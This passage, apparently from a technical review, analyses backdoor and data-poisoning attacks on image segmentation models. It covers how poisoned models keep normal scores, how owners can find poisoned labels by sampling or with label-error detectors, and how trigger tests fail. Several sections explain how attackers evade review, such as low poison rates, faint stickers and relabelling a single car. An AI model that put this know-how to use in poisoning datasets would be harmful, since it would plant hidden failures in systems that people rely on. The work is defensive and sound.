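Model owners worry when scores fall. Bishoff and colleagues explain the clean score by saying that an attacker wants to avoid a noticeable drop, and the line attack easily avoids one. They add that the victim would think the model had improved, which few people would investigate.

The poison is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The unpoisoned RGB model mislabels 13.5% of the pixels in the clean test tiles, and the line model mislabels 8.7%, so false labels in a tenth of the training images would have had to prevent more than a third of the model's mistakes. The gain is also nearly the same for both shapes and all four input designs. When Li and colleagues used a black line on ordinary photographs, the clean score changed by less than one point.

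The runs may have differed in some other way. For example, the line and square models may have been scored on different test tiles, or with a different treatment of the pixels labelled "unclassified", which the unpoisoned models often got wrong. This is a guess, since Bishoff and colleagues don't give a cause. If it is right, most of the 40 standard deviations come from that difference, and the line attack might be as hard to spot from its clean score as the texture attack.

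### Clean scores after other attacks

Results from street scenes don't give the owner a reliable rule either. Zhang and colleagues list clean mIoU scores (in per cent) for three networks trained on BDD100K, without poison and with each of their four main attacks.

| Network | No poison | Car to person | Car to road | Road to car | Sidewalk to road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.8 |
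| PSPNet | 58.9 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 49.8 | 49.1 |
| DeepLabV3 | 60.6 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.7 | 57.4 |

The paper describes the poisoned models' scores as comparable to the clean ones. That is fair for ConvNeXt-T, but PSPNet lost eight to ten points in three of the four attacks, and an owner who expected 59% would notice a score of 49%. Without repeated unpoisoned runs, it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the poison.

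Poisoning doesn't consistently raise or lower the clean score. Across all the triggers and class pairs that Zhang and colleagues tried on ConvNeXt-T, the clean score ranged from 59.4% to 64.6%, and some backdoored models scored higher than the unpoisoned one.

Brosch and Maag trained two networks on Cityscapes with eight attacks each. SegFormer scored 80.5% without poison and 75.8% on average with it. One attack caused most of that drop. The worst of the eight models scored 48.3%, so the other seven must have averaged 79.7%, less than a point below the unpoisoned model. With DeepLabV3+, the unpoisoned model scored 78.7%, the worst poisoned model scored 63.3%, and the other seven averaged 74.7%. At least one of those seven scored slightly higher than the unpoisoned model.

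A large unexplained drop in accuracy is a good reason to look at the data, though bad labels or a failed training run could also cause it. A normal score is very weak evidence that the data is clean.

### Why the triggered score stayed up

The other half of the stealth claim is about the triggered score, which only someone who knows the trigger can compute. That person could also measure the ASR directly and would find that both attacks succeed about nine times in ten.

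The triggered score is doubtful even for comparing attacks, because it depends on how much of the image the attack affects and which answer counts as correct. Bishoff and colleagues don't state how much area the inserted texture covers, or whether the correct label there is "building" or whatever was underneath. Judging by their numbers, a successful attack seems to count as an error for the line trigger but as a correct answer for the texture trigger.

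The table shows the pixel accuracy of the RGB model under each rule. The values marked "about" are estimates.

| Attack | Clean images | Triggered, success counts as an error | Triggered, success counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.913 | 0.817 (reported) | about 0.91 |
| Texture | 0.868 | about 0.79 | 0.872 (reported) |

Accuracy falls by 0.096 when the line trigger appears. If the model normally labels about 90% of foliage correctly, foliage must fill roughly a tenth of the pixels for its mislabeling to explain that drop. If the output were scored against the attacker's labels, 92% of those pixels would count as correct, and accuracy would return to about its original level.

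The estimate for the texture again assumes that the patches cover 11% of the pixels and that 15% of that area was already building. The model keeps its score of 0.868 on the other 89% and is right under the patches only where there was a building.

With the same rule for both attacks, most of the contrast disappears. Either both scores drop by about 0.08 to 0.10 or neither drops.

### Two scores, one measurement

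Bishoff and colleagues support their claim with both mIoU and pixel accuracy, but in their tables each score can be calculated from the other. Their pooled mIoU counts every wrong pixel twice in the denominator, so a pixel accuracy of p always gives an mIoU of p / (2 − p).

The formula reproduces the RGB model's reported scores to within about 0.001, which is as close as the rounding allows.

| Model and images | Pixel accuracy p | p / (2 − p) | Reported mIoU |
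|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, clean | 0.865 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| Line, clean | 0.913 | 0.840 | 0.841 |
| Line, triggered | 0.817 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Texture, clean | 0.868 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| Texture, triggered | 0.872 | 0.773 | 0.774 |

The texture model looks normal on both scores, but pooled mIoU adds no evidence because it is calculated from pixel accuracy. In this range, the formula turns a one-point difference in pixel accuracy into a difference of about one and a half points in pooled mIoU, so the line model's drop of 0.096 in accuracy becomes a drop of 0.150 in pooled mIoU.

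Pooling also hides damage to small classes. Suppose elevated roads cover 0.1% of the pixels, and a model that used to label 90% of them correctly now gets them all wrong. Pixel accuracy falls by 0.0009 and pooled mIoU by about 0.0014, less than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. The unpoisoned RGB model scores 0.87 on elevated roads, so a plain average over the five named classes would fall by about 0.17 if that score dropped to zero.

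### Scores for each class

A large drop in one class's score can also be hard to see in the plain average when there are many classes. ADE20K has 150, so if a model's score for people fell from 70% to zero, the average would drop by less than half a percentage point.

Something like this may have happened in the person-to-palm attack by Li and colleagues with a wall as the trigger. The clean score hardly moved, but pixel accuracy fell by 1.3 to 1.5 points, probably because walls in the ordinary test photographs set off the backdoor. People take up many more pixels than most of the 150 classes, which would explain why pixel accuracy suffered more. (Unlike the satellite scores, these two can disagree. A pixel accuracy of 73.3% would give a pooled mIoU of 57.9%, and the reported mIoU is 35.3%.)

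An owner should therefore check the score of every class separately, which requires no extra run of the model after the usual test. A confusion matrix is even better. This table counts how many pixels of each true class the model assigned to each other class. A backdoor that ordinary images trigger would leave an excess in one cell, such as person to palm, but not in the cell for the reverse error. Brosch and Maag point out that natural errors usually aren't concentrated in one direction. Some classes are easy to confuse that way, though, so someone still needs to look at the images behind a suspicious cell.

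This check works best for natural triggers, because the test set may already contain them. A clean test set won't contain a black line or a cartoon poster, so the backdoor stays inactive and the cell for its target error looks normal. For the satellite texture attack, the most relevant cell would be foliage predicted as building, since real trees might activate a backdoor that responds to pasted trees.

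### Repeated training runs

Scores for rare classes probably vary more between runs than the overall score does, so an owner who finds one low score should train the model again before drawing conclusions. Three to five runs would show whether the low score persists.

These runs all use the same data, so if it is poisoned, all of them may contain the backdoor. Comparing them shows the random variation, but an unpoisoned reference requires training on data that the owner trusts.

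Even with such data, confirming a small shift takes many training runs. With a standard deviation of 0.002, five runs on each dataset would be enough to establish a difference of 0.006. A difference of 0.001, which is all the texture attack caused in the near-infrared model, would need about 72 runs on each dataset to reach three standard errors. Bishoff and colleagues trained each model for 150 to 180 passes through the data on eight graphics processors.

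The two datasets would also differ in ways unrelated to the poison. Bishoff and colleagues note that models trained on a single city perform differently because building density and foliage season vary. A score gap of a few thousandths between two sources would not be surprising, so for an attack this subtle, the extra computing is better used elsewhere.

### A test set from another source

Many model owners randomly split one downloaded dataset into training and test images. If a tenth of the dataset's images carry a trigger and false labels, about a tenth of the test images will too, and a backdoored model will score higher for reproducing the attacker's labels.

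The person-to-palm results show how misleading this can be. On ordinary photographs, the DeepLabv3 model with the black-line backdoor had a pixel accuracy of 73.6%, and the unpoisoned model had 73.3%. On photographs with the line, apparently scored against the attacker's labels, the backdoored model had 74.2% and the unpoisoned one 67.5%. If a fifth of the test photographs had the line, the overall scores would be 73.7% for the backdoored model and 72.1% for the unpoisoned one, so an owner choosing between them on accuracy would pick the backdoored model.

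A test set from another source avoids this problem, provided the attacker couldn't alter it. It should use the same kind of camera, image preparation and labelling rules as the training set, or those differences will hide any effect of poisoning on the scores. A small test set can be useful for common classes, but a rare class may need images chosen for it.

The owner can then compare how their own model and one trained elsewhere score on the two test sets. If the outside model does about as well as the owner's on the trusted set but clearly worse on the supplied set, some of the supplied labels may be false. Differences in how suppliers label images would cause a similar gap, but it would be spread over many images, whereas poisoning would concentrate it in some of them.

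The accuracy score can reveal the attack only if the test set includes correctly labeled images that contain the trigger. None of these sets is likely to include such images for an artificial trigger. A sample of images from the model's actual use might, if the owner pays someone to label it. But if the trigger appears in one image in 10,000, a random sample of 500 will miss it 95% of the time.

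## Checking the training images and labels

An owner who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Most of the attacks described so far put false labels in the masks, and a person can see these errors, such as a car labeled "road", by laying the mask over its photograph. Finding the altered images among thousands of ordinary ones is harder. Software can help, but probably not if it was trained on the same poisoned data.

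### What a reviewer would see

A fine-grained attack leaves masks that don't match their images and a shape that recurs across those images. The masks are the better place to look because the shape can be hard to see. On a car 80 pixels wide, BADSEG's sticker for the car-to-road attack is only a faint spot ten pixels across. The attacker can make the sticker even fainter with little loss of effectiveness, since Zhang and colleagues still measured an attack success rate of 89% at 20% opacity. When the trigger is a wall that was already in the scene, the mask is the only evidence.

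In the texture attack, the mask keeps the annotator's neat building outlines, but the image shows treetops inside them. A reviewer who checks only whether the outlines are tidy will miss the poisoning. Each tile that Bishoff and colleagues poisoned shows about 500 metres of city with trees on every roof, which is implausible even though a single roof garden would not be.

Satellite data with a near-infrared band may allow a quicker check. Foliage is bright in that band, so the owner could sort all regions labeled "building" by near-infrared brightness and look at the brightest few hundred. Poisoned roofs should be among them, along with any real roof gardens. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would miss a texture about as bright in that band as an ordinary roof.

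### How many images to look at

Suppose that a share p of the images is poisoned and that the reviewer recognises a share r of the poisoned images. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n images is

1 − (1 − p·r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned image, the sample size n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p·r). The last column of the table gives the sample size needed to find two.

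| Poison rate | Share recognised | Images to find one | Images to find two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 | 46 |
| 10% | 30% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 473 |
| 1% | 30% | 998 | 1,580 |

The second find matters because unpoisoned datasets also contain many label errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) lists 459 in the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a carefully annotated dataset. One car missing from the labels is therefore weak evidence of poisoning until a second missing car with the same sticker makes the evidence much stronger.

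The formula assumes a random sample from a dataset much larger than the sample. For a small dataset, slightly fewer images need to be checked. If 30 of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images were poisoned, checking about 280 would be enough, instead of 299.

It also assumes that the reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each poisoned image, or that 30% of the poisoned images are obvious. If the 30% is instead the chance that this reviewer would ever notice this kind of trigger, their chance of finding a poisoned image stays below 30% however many images they look at. Two reviewers with different habits would then help more than a larger sample. The 30% is only an example, because none of the segmentation papers here measured how many poisoned images people recognise.

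A small sample can also be falsely reassuring. An owner who checks 29 images, assuming the 10% poisoning rate that the papers mostly use, has a 75% chance of drawing no poisoned images if the real rate is 1%.

If an attacker relabels every car in an image, the mask contains no cars, so a reviewer can find poisoned images faster by sampling only masks without cars. Suppose that 95% of the images in a street collection show cars and that the attacker has relabelled all the cars in 1% of the images. Masks without cars now make up 6% of the collection, and one in six of them is poisoned. A random sample of 17 of these masks has a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, whereas a sample from the whole collection would need 299 masks. The reduction is smaller for classes that are often absent anyway. For example, if the attacker relabels people and they appear in 40% of images, the reviewer would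 need about 180 masks. The method fails if the attacker relabels only one of several cars in an image.

### What the similarity scores measure

Papers on attacks often support a claim of stealth with scores that compare each poisoned image with its original. Zhang and colleagues use three. The first is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), already used above for the black line:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

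where MSE is the average squared change per colour value. Each additional 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in MSE. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, usually in small windows whose results are then averaged, and is 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network and measures how far apart their features are, so identical images score 0.

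| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer | 24.5 | 0.987 | 0.043 |
| Object-Free | 28.5 | 0.965 | 0.028 |
| BADSEG, road to car | 35.0 | 0.987 | 0.017 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 40.4 | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| BADSEG, red cars only | 42.7 | 0.995 | 0.015 |
| BADSEG, one car | 52.3 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The PSNR values don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that poisoned images from the single-car attack are "visually indistinguishable" from clean ones. Putting the sticker on one car instead of all cars raises PSNR by 12 decibels, which means MSE falls by a factor of 15. If the sticker has the same design in both attacks, most of that gain comes from putting it on fewer cars, and it would be just as easy to see on the one car that has it.

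A trigger can have a high PSNR and still be easy to see. If a patch covers 0.1% of the pixels and differs from the background by 100 grey levels, then MSE is 0.001 × 100² = 10 and PSNR is 38 decibels. In a full-size Cityscapes photograph, that patch could be a square of 46 by 46 pixels, which may be plainly visible. Changing every pixel by about three grey levels gives the same PSNR, but hardly anyone would notice it. SSIM has a similar weakness because most of the image is unchanged. The Influencer attack and the road-to-car attack have the same SSIM, although their PSNR values differ by more than ten decibels.

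None of the three scores uses the mask. For the wall trigger that Li and colleagues used, SSIM would be 1 and LPIPS 0, even though the masks label the people as palm trees.

Bishoff and colleagues don't report similarity scores, but a rough estimate is possible. If buildings cover 15% of a tile and the foliage differs from the roofs by about 50 grey levels, the texture attack would have a PSNR of 22 decibels. The black square, assuming a difference of 100 levels, would have a PSNR of 34 decibels. By this measure, the texture attack, which they call stealthier, alters the images far more.

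An owner usually can't compute these similarity scores, because they require the unaltered originals. An owner who has a trusted copy doesn't need the scores, because comparing the files byte by byte will find every altered image and mask.

### Software that looks for wrong labels

Researchers have built tools to find honest annotation mistakes in segmentation datasets, and a false label planted by an attacker is also a wrong label. Rottmann and Reese (2022), in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning*, describe what they believe is the first such method. It works as follows:

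1. Train a segmentation network on part of the data and run it on images that it did not see in training.
2. Join neighbouring pixels with the same predicted class into regions, so that a predicted car becomes one object instead of thousands of pixels.
3. Keep the regions that the mask contradicts. In the experiments, these were regions that shared no pixel with the same class in the mask.
4. Estimate how likely each of these predictions is to be correct. A second, smaller model does this from the region's size and shape and the network's uncertainty about its pixels.
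5. Sort the regions by that probability and have a person check them from the top.

Checking whole regions avoids many false alarms along the edges of objects, where the network's predictions are uncertain. If the network confidently predicts a car in the middle of an area labeled "road", that region goes to the top of the list.

To test the method, Rottmann and Reese removed 166 objects from Cityscapes masks. With the better of the two networks they trained, the method found 96 and raised 170 false alarms. Checking every contradicted region without the ranking would have found 127, but with 2,117 false alarms. With the weaker network, the method found only 59. Rottmann and Reese also looked for real mistakes in the Cityscapes training set and confirmed 115 among the top 200 candidates.

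The method starts from objects that the network predicts, so it can't find objects that exist only in the mask. It would miss the phantom cars in BADSEG's road-to-car attack, because the network correctly predicts road there and most of the predicted road region agrees with the mask.

Penquitt and colleagues deliberately damage a dataset's masks by deleting objects, changing their class or adding ones that aren't in the image, then train a detector to outline the damage. The detector receives the image, the mask, an ordinary segmentation network's prediction and a map of where the mask and prediction differ.

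| Errors in Cityscapes | Method | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,106 simulated | Rottmann and Reese | 1,029 (33%) | 4,640 |
| 3,106 simulated | Penquitt and colleagues | 2,975 (96%) | 4,423 |
| 459 real | Rottmann and Reese | 274 (60%) | 4,038 |
| 459 real | Penquitt and colleagues | 323 (70%) | 4,568 |

The first comparison flatters the newer method. About a third of the simulated errors were invented objects, which the older method can't detect, and the newer one had trained on errors made in the same way. On real errors, the lead shrinks to ten percentage points, and a reviewer has to check about 15 candidates for each error. (Some of the false alarms may be real errors that nobody has confirmed yet.)

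A simpler approach scores whole images. Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, take the probability sᵢ that a network gives to the annotated class at each pixel and combine these values into

s = Σ sᵢ · exp((1 − sᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((1 − sᵢ)/τ), with τ = 0.1

This average gives far more weight to the pixels with the lowest probabilities. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.02 to the pixels of a relabelled car, which make up 5% of the image, and 0.95 to the rest. The plain average is 0.90, which looks normal, but the weighted score is 0.02. However, a correctly labelled image scores 0.03 if the network assigns a probability of 0.02 to just 1% of its pixels, so the ranking is reliable only if the network is accurate.

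Lad and Mueller found this score particularly effective on computer-generated street scenes. In one of their tests, 30% of the images had the labels of two classes swapped, so that buildings, for example, were labeled "vegetation". This resembles a dirty-label attack, except that the swaps came without a trigger.

### When the network has learned the poison

None of these three papers tests poisoned data, so what follows is inference. The main problem is probably that the label errors they test have no trigger. All three methods look for disagreement between a network's prediction and a mask. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so a network trained on a dataset with some of them still mostly predicts the correct class. Poisoned labels follow the trigger, so a network that has learned the backdoor will label a car with the sticker as road, which matches the attacker's mask.

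Rottmann and Reese suggest checking an entire dataset by cross-validation, which means splitting it into parts and checking each part with a network trained on the others. The other parts have about the same poison rate, so each network is also trained on poisoned data, and the method would work best against attacks that mostly fail. With BADSEG's car-to-road attack at its usual rate, the network would probably agree with the false mask on about 94% of the car pixels. With the basic Influencer attack at a 1% rate, which succeeded on only 28% of the car pixels, the network would still contradict most of the false labels.

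A result from Penquitt and colleagues supports this. Their detector did slightly better when they removed the photograph from its input and left only the mask, the prediction and the difference map. It seems to work mainly by comparing labels with predictions, so if the two agree, it will probably miss a poisoned label even with the photograph. Zhang and colleagues also found that poisoned and clean images had similar training losses, as one would expect once a network has learned the attacker's labels.

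The owner therefore needs a network trained on other data. For a doubtful copy of Cityscapes, the owner could use a network trained on BDD100K, which has the same classes. It will be less accurate on the unfamiliar photographs and raise more false alarms, but its training data did not link this attacker's sticker to road. It should label the car as a car, which would put the car on the list of candidates. The owner can then count the candidates by class pair. Honest errors would be spread over many pairs, while a dirty-label attack on cars would produce many cars labeled "road". Many of those cars would also be larger than the planted errors in the tests on Cityscapes, which covered at most 10,000 pixels each, or 0.5% of the image.

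Label-error detection can't expose a clean-label attack with small perturbations, because the labels are correct. For example, a perturbed image of a car still looks like a car, its mask has the label "car", and even a trusted network predicts "car", so the prediction matches the label.

The texture attack falls in between. A network trained on clean satellite images would probably label the tree-covered roofs as foliage, contradicting the mask, so the roofs would be flagged for review. The owner's own poisoned network wouldn't flag them, because its predictions would match the mask. Even when the roofs are flagged, a reviewer who sees a building outline filled with trees might still accept "building" as the right label.

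### Fewer poisoned images are harder to find

An attacker can make review harder by poisoning fewer images. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) varied the number of poisoned samples used to attack image classifiers. With fewer poisoned samples, the backdoor was harder to detect but easier to remove. They argue that researchers underestimate defences by testing detection and repair separately, because a real attacker has to evade detection and withstand repair. However, they measured whether a defender could detect a backdoor in a trained model, so we can infer little from their results about how easily a person would find the poisoned images.

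Nobody seems to have measured how either kind of detectability changes with the poison rate in segmentation. But the sampling formula gives the number of images a reviewer would have to check at each rate, assuming the reviewer recognises every poisoned image. The table lists these numbers alongside the ASR of two versions of the Influencer attack on Cityscapes.

| Poison rate | Images to find one | ASR, trigger in a random place | ASR, with scattered false labels |
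|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 29 | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 59 | 62.1% | 92.5% |
| 1% | 299 | 27.7% | 66.9% |

Reducing the share of poisoned images from 20% to 5% quadruples the reviewer's work. It weakens the basic version of the attack by 31 percentage points, but the version with scattered labels by only four. The coloured grain makes the scattered-label version easier to spot, though, so a reviewer would recognise nearly all of its poisoned images but might miss many from the basic version.

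BADSEG's single-car attack may offer the attacker a better trade-off between success and detection. Its attack success rate was 93% when half of the training images were poisoned and still 85% when only 5% were. Each poisoned mask has one wrong car among correct ones, so a reviewer might recognise few of them. If a reviewer recognised 30% of the poisoned masks, they would need to check 199 images for a 95% chance of finding one at the 5% poisoning rate.

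Manual review becomes impractical at much lower poison rates. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite a backdoor in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that needed only 400 poisoned examples among 400 million. A reviewer would have to look at about three million random examples for a 95% chance of seeing one of them. The segmentation experiments described here used poison rates of 1% or higher, and it is unknown how far below that an attack could still work.

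## Testing inputs and models for a hidden trigger

An owner who cannot inspect the training data can still test the model and its input images. Image tests check each input for a trigger, so they can detect an attack only once a trigger has arrived. Model tests check for a backdoor before anyone relies on the model, but they have to find a trigger the owner has never seen. Neither kind has worked reliably on segmentation models, and nobody seems to have tried either on the texture attack.

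### Three tests for a suspicious image

Zhang and colleagues adapted three image tests from classification and ran them against nine attacks: the 2021 black-line attack, the Object-Free and Influencer attacks, and six versions of BADSEG.

STRIP, from 2019, overlays other pictures on the incoming image and runs the model on each blend. A classifier's answer for a clean picture should change with the overlay, while a trigger should keep forcing the same answer. STRIP measures this with the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

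H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

which is low when the model is sure of one class. Unusually low entropy is therefore suspicious. For segmentation, Zhang and colleagues calculated the entropy at every pixel and then combined the values into one score per image.

That assumption may not hold well for street photographs. The road is nearly always at the bottom and the sky at the top, so a blend of two clean photographs can still give stable labels over much of the image. Blending also fades the trigger, so a sticker that was already only 40% opaque might stop working.

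TeCo, from 2023, damages the image in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, and records how severe each kind of damage must be before the prediction changes. For a clean image, that severity should be about the same for every kind. A trigger might survive fog but not blur, which would make the severities uneven. In the segmentation version, a prediction counts as changed when its mIoU with the prediction for the undamaged image drops below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues also describe a simpler rule that flags any image whose mIoU drops too far, and it isn't clear which rule produced the reported results. The test needs at least 15 extra runs of the model for every image.

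Beatrix, also from 2023, needs access to the model's internal features. It uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ Fᵢ(x) · Fⱼ(x)

Fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i at position x. Beatrix compares these sums with those of clean images from the same class and flags unusual ones. A street photograph has no single class, so Zhang and colleagues used the class that covers the most pixels, usually road, and then repeated the test with car. They took the largest class from the true mask. An owner wouldn't have that mask for a new image, but could use the model's prediction instead.

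The table gives each test's recall, the percentage of triggered images it flagged. TeCo's figures are for its loosest threshold. STRIP's area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | STRIP, AUC | STRIP | TeCo | Beatrix, largest class | Beatrix, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black line | 0.45 | 2.6 | 25.2 | 0 | 1 |
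| Object-Free | 0.48 | 1.7 | 23.7 | 6 | 1 |
| Influencer | 0.46 | 4.1 | 31.1 | 10 | 20 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 0.43 | 10.7 | 17.4 | 8 | 0 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 0.50 | 8.6 | 38.3 | 1 | 0 |
| BADSEG, road to car | 0.52 | 9.9 | 11.8 | 4 | 11 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 0.49 | 3.6 | 14.5 | 6 | 55 |
| BADSEG, one car | 0.48 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 7 | 6 |
| BADSEG, red cars | 0.49 | 8.0 | 26.9 | 5 | 12 |

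STRIP's AUC was below 0.5 for seven of the nine attacks, so clean images looked slightly more suspicious than triggered ones. The black line is a poor case for judging any of the three tests, because its backdoor affected only 18% of the victim pixels in this experiment. Most of the triggered images probably contained little for a test to find.

Beatrix did well on one attack, sidewalk to road, where it found 55 of 100 triggered images but also flagged 24 of 100 clean ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changes to the background affect more of the image and so shift its overall statistics more. But Beatrix found those 55 images using the features for car, and found only six using those for the largest class. If a large change to the background were the whole explanation, the largest class should have worked at least as well.

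### How an image-wide score hides a missing car

Zhang and colleagues blame the poor results on the small area that the attacks change. Most of a triggered image keeps its normal labels, whereas a backdoor in a classifier changes the whole output.

Suppose that a car fills 5% of a photograph and that STRIP's entropy averages 1.0 on ordinary pixels but only 0.2 on the attacked ones. The average for the whole image is then

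0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96

If the averages of clean images vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attack moves the score by 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would catch about 11% of triggered ones. For a car that fills 1% of the image, it would catch 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. The everything-to-wall attack that Li and colleagues tested changes every pixel, so an image-wide score would be much more likely to detect it.

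TeCo's mIoU averages over classes, so it gives a vanished class more weight than an average over pixels would. If damage to the image disables the trigger and the cars return, one of perhaps ten classes in the picture no longer matches the original prediction. But the damage also changes the predictions for the other classes. A change as large as the one that simulated snow caused in the satellite tests could easily hide the return of a few cars.

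TeCo's recall was 38% when the attack relabeled every car as road and 21% when it relabeled only one, consistent with larger changes being easier to detect. But recall was only 17% when the attack relabeled every car as a person. The size of the affected area can't explain the drop from 38% to 17%, because the same cars were relabeled in both cases.

A score for each pixel or region would avoid the averaging. The adapted version of STRIP produces a map of entropy values, but Zhang and colleagues report only the combined score. Brosch and Maag's RePAIR method compares evidence pixel by pixel, but it is designed to correct the output rather than to detect an attack.

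Pixel scores also produce false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 0.1% of pixels marks about 2,100 in every clean, full-size Cityscapes photograph, as many as a car 70 pixels wide and 30 high. A rule that looks for solid patches could ignore these pixels if they are scattered. But models are often uncertain along the edges of objects and on small, distant objects, and false alarms would probably form clusters there.

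A simpler change would be to give the most suspicious pixels more weight when averaging the pixel values. Lad and Mueller used this kind of average to find wrong labels, and it could also be applied to an entropy map. However, it would also give more weight to the most stable patch of an ordinary road, so it is unclear whether this would help.

### Over 400 false alarms for each trigger found

TeCo's best result was a recall of 38% on the car-to-road attack, with an AUC of 0.61. Its usefulness to an owner depends on how many clean images it also flags. Zhang and colleagues don't report that number, but it can be calculated from their other figures.

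An AUC normally covers all possible thresholds, so choosing a stricter one shouldn't change it. Theirs fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and then to 0.50 as the threshold became stricter, so they must have calculated it from the yes-or-no decisions at each threshold. In that case

AUC = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

and the false-positive rate is 1 + 0.383 − 2 × 0.610 = 0.163. The recall, accuracy and F1 score that they list for this test lead to the same 16%. It is also the rate to expect from a threshold one standard deviation above the mean if the scores are bell-shaped.

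If one image in 1,000 contains a trigger, testing 1,000 images produces on average about 163 false alarms (999 × 0.163) and 0.38 correct alarms, or about 430 false alarms for each trigger found. The next threshold, at two standard deviations, hardly improves this ratio.

| Car-to-road attack | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images flagged | 38.3% | 7.6% |
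| Clean images flagged | 16.3% | 2.8% |
| False alarms per correct one, with 1 image in 1,000 triggered | about 430 | about 360 |
| False alarms per correct one, with 1 image in 10 triggered | about 4 | about 3 |

At three standard deviations, TeCo flagged nothing at all. (Its accuracy there should equal the share of clean images, which would be 50% for the 500 clean and 500 triggered images that Zhang and colleagues say they used. They list 54% for most attacks and 67% for sidewalk to road, so the two groups can't have been equal. This doesn't affect the rates above.)

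The ratio of false alarms to correct ones is worse for the other attacks. On the road-to-car attack, TeCo flagged 15% of clean images and 12% of triggered ones, which works out to nearly 1,300 false alarms for each correct one. Beatrix's best result, on the sidewalk-to-road attack, works out to about 440 to one.

A detector with 38% recall would have to flag fewer than one clean image in 2,600 for its false alarms not to outnumber its correct ones. Tests on a few hundred images can't establish such a low rate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 500 clean images, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%. When images come from a moving camera, a harmless scene that sets off a false alarm will probably set off another in the next frame.

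The last row of the table suggests that such tests are better used to choose which training images to review. If 10% of the training images are poisoned by an attack that TeCo detects as well as car to road, about 21% of the images it flags would be poisoned. A reviewer would need to check 13 flagged images instead of 29 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For an attack like road to car, the flagged images would contain a smaller share of poisoned ones than a random sample.

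### Frequency tests and covering up one region at a time

A frequency test breaks an image into waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail, and checks for unusual amounts of any of them. A pasted patch with sharp edges can add fine detail that a camera would not have produced. Brosch and Maag list this test as a way to detect triggers, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report a result for segmentation. A single frequency score for the whole image would have the same weakness as STRIP's average. The test also can't detect a trigger that was already in the scene, such as a wall, because it adds no unusual frequencies to the image.

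Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, use a more local test for image classifiers. Their method, TRIM, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model.
2. Discard very small regions, and skip those larger than a quarter of the image, which are probably the main object or the background.
3. Cover one remaining region at a time with a plausible filling and run the classifier again.
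4. Flag the region if the classifier's answer changes.

TRIM then fills in all the flagged regions and uses the classifier's prediction for the repaired image. It needs no clean images and no access to the model beyond its predictions. On small images from CIFAR-10, it cut the average success rate of five attacks from 98% to 4%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images by six percentage points. It also worked on images with two triggers and on triggers split into several parts. It was less effective against triggers that differ from image to image, which still succeeded 16% of the time.

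Covering part of an image to look for a trigger could also work for segmentation. If covering a cartoon poster makes a car appear elsewhere in the output, the poster may well be the trigger. The model's owner would have to compare only the labels outside the covered area, since the labels inside it change whenever an object is removed.

The size limits could exclude some segmentation triggers. BADSEG's sticker can be a faint spot ten pixels wide, which the Segment Anything Model might not outline or TRIM might discard. Large triggers have hardly been tested either. The biggest simple patch in the experiments was 7 by 7 pixels, just under 5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

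False alarms would remain a problem. In the tests with more complex triggers, TRIM's false-positive rates were 3% to 6%. If one image in 1,000 contained a trigger, TRIM would raise about 30 to 60 false alarms for each triggered image, even if it detected every trigger. Speed also limits its use in a vehicle, since each filling takes almost six seconds with an image generator, or 0.02 seconds with a simpler method.

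### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a backdoor in a classifier without waiting for a triggered image. It picks a possible target class and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer on clean images. The quantity to minimise is

Σₓ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), target) + α·|m|

Here x is a clean image, t is the pattern, m is how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, f is the model and L is the loss for the target class. The last term penalises large patterns, with weight α. The search runs once for each class. Most classes should need a large change to the image, so if one class needs only a small patch, that patch is probably the trigger or something that works like it.

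Mao and colleagues adapted this to segmentation in the paper that introduced the Object-Free attack. Their version, Segment Cleanse, reconstructs possible triggers on objects and retrains the model to ignore them. Brosch and Maag tested it on the Cityscapes models they had poisoned with eight attacks, giving it 1,000 clean images but not the target class. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after Segment Cleanse.

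| Attack | DeepLabV3+, before | DeepLabV3+, after | SegFormer, before | SegFormer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer, near the victim | 88.6 | 0.4 | 26.4 | 21.1 |
| Influencer, scattered labels | 97.4 | 0.9 | 28.7 | 22.7 |
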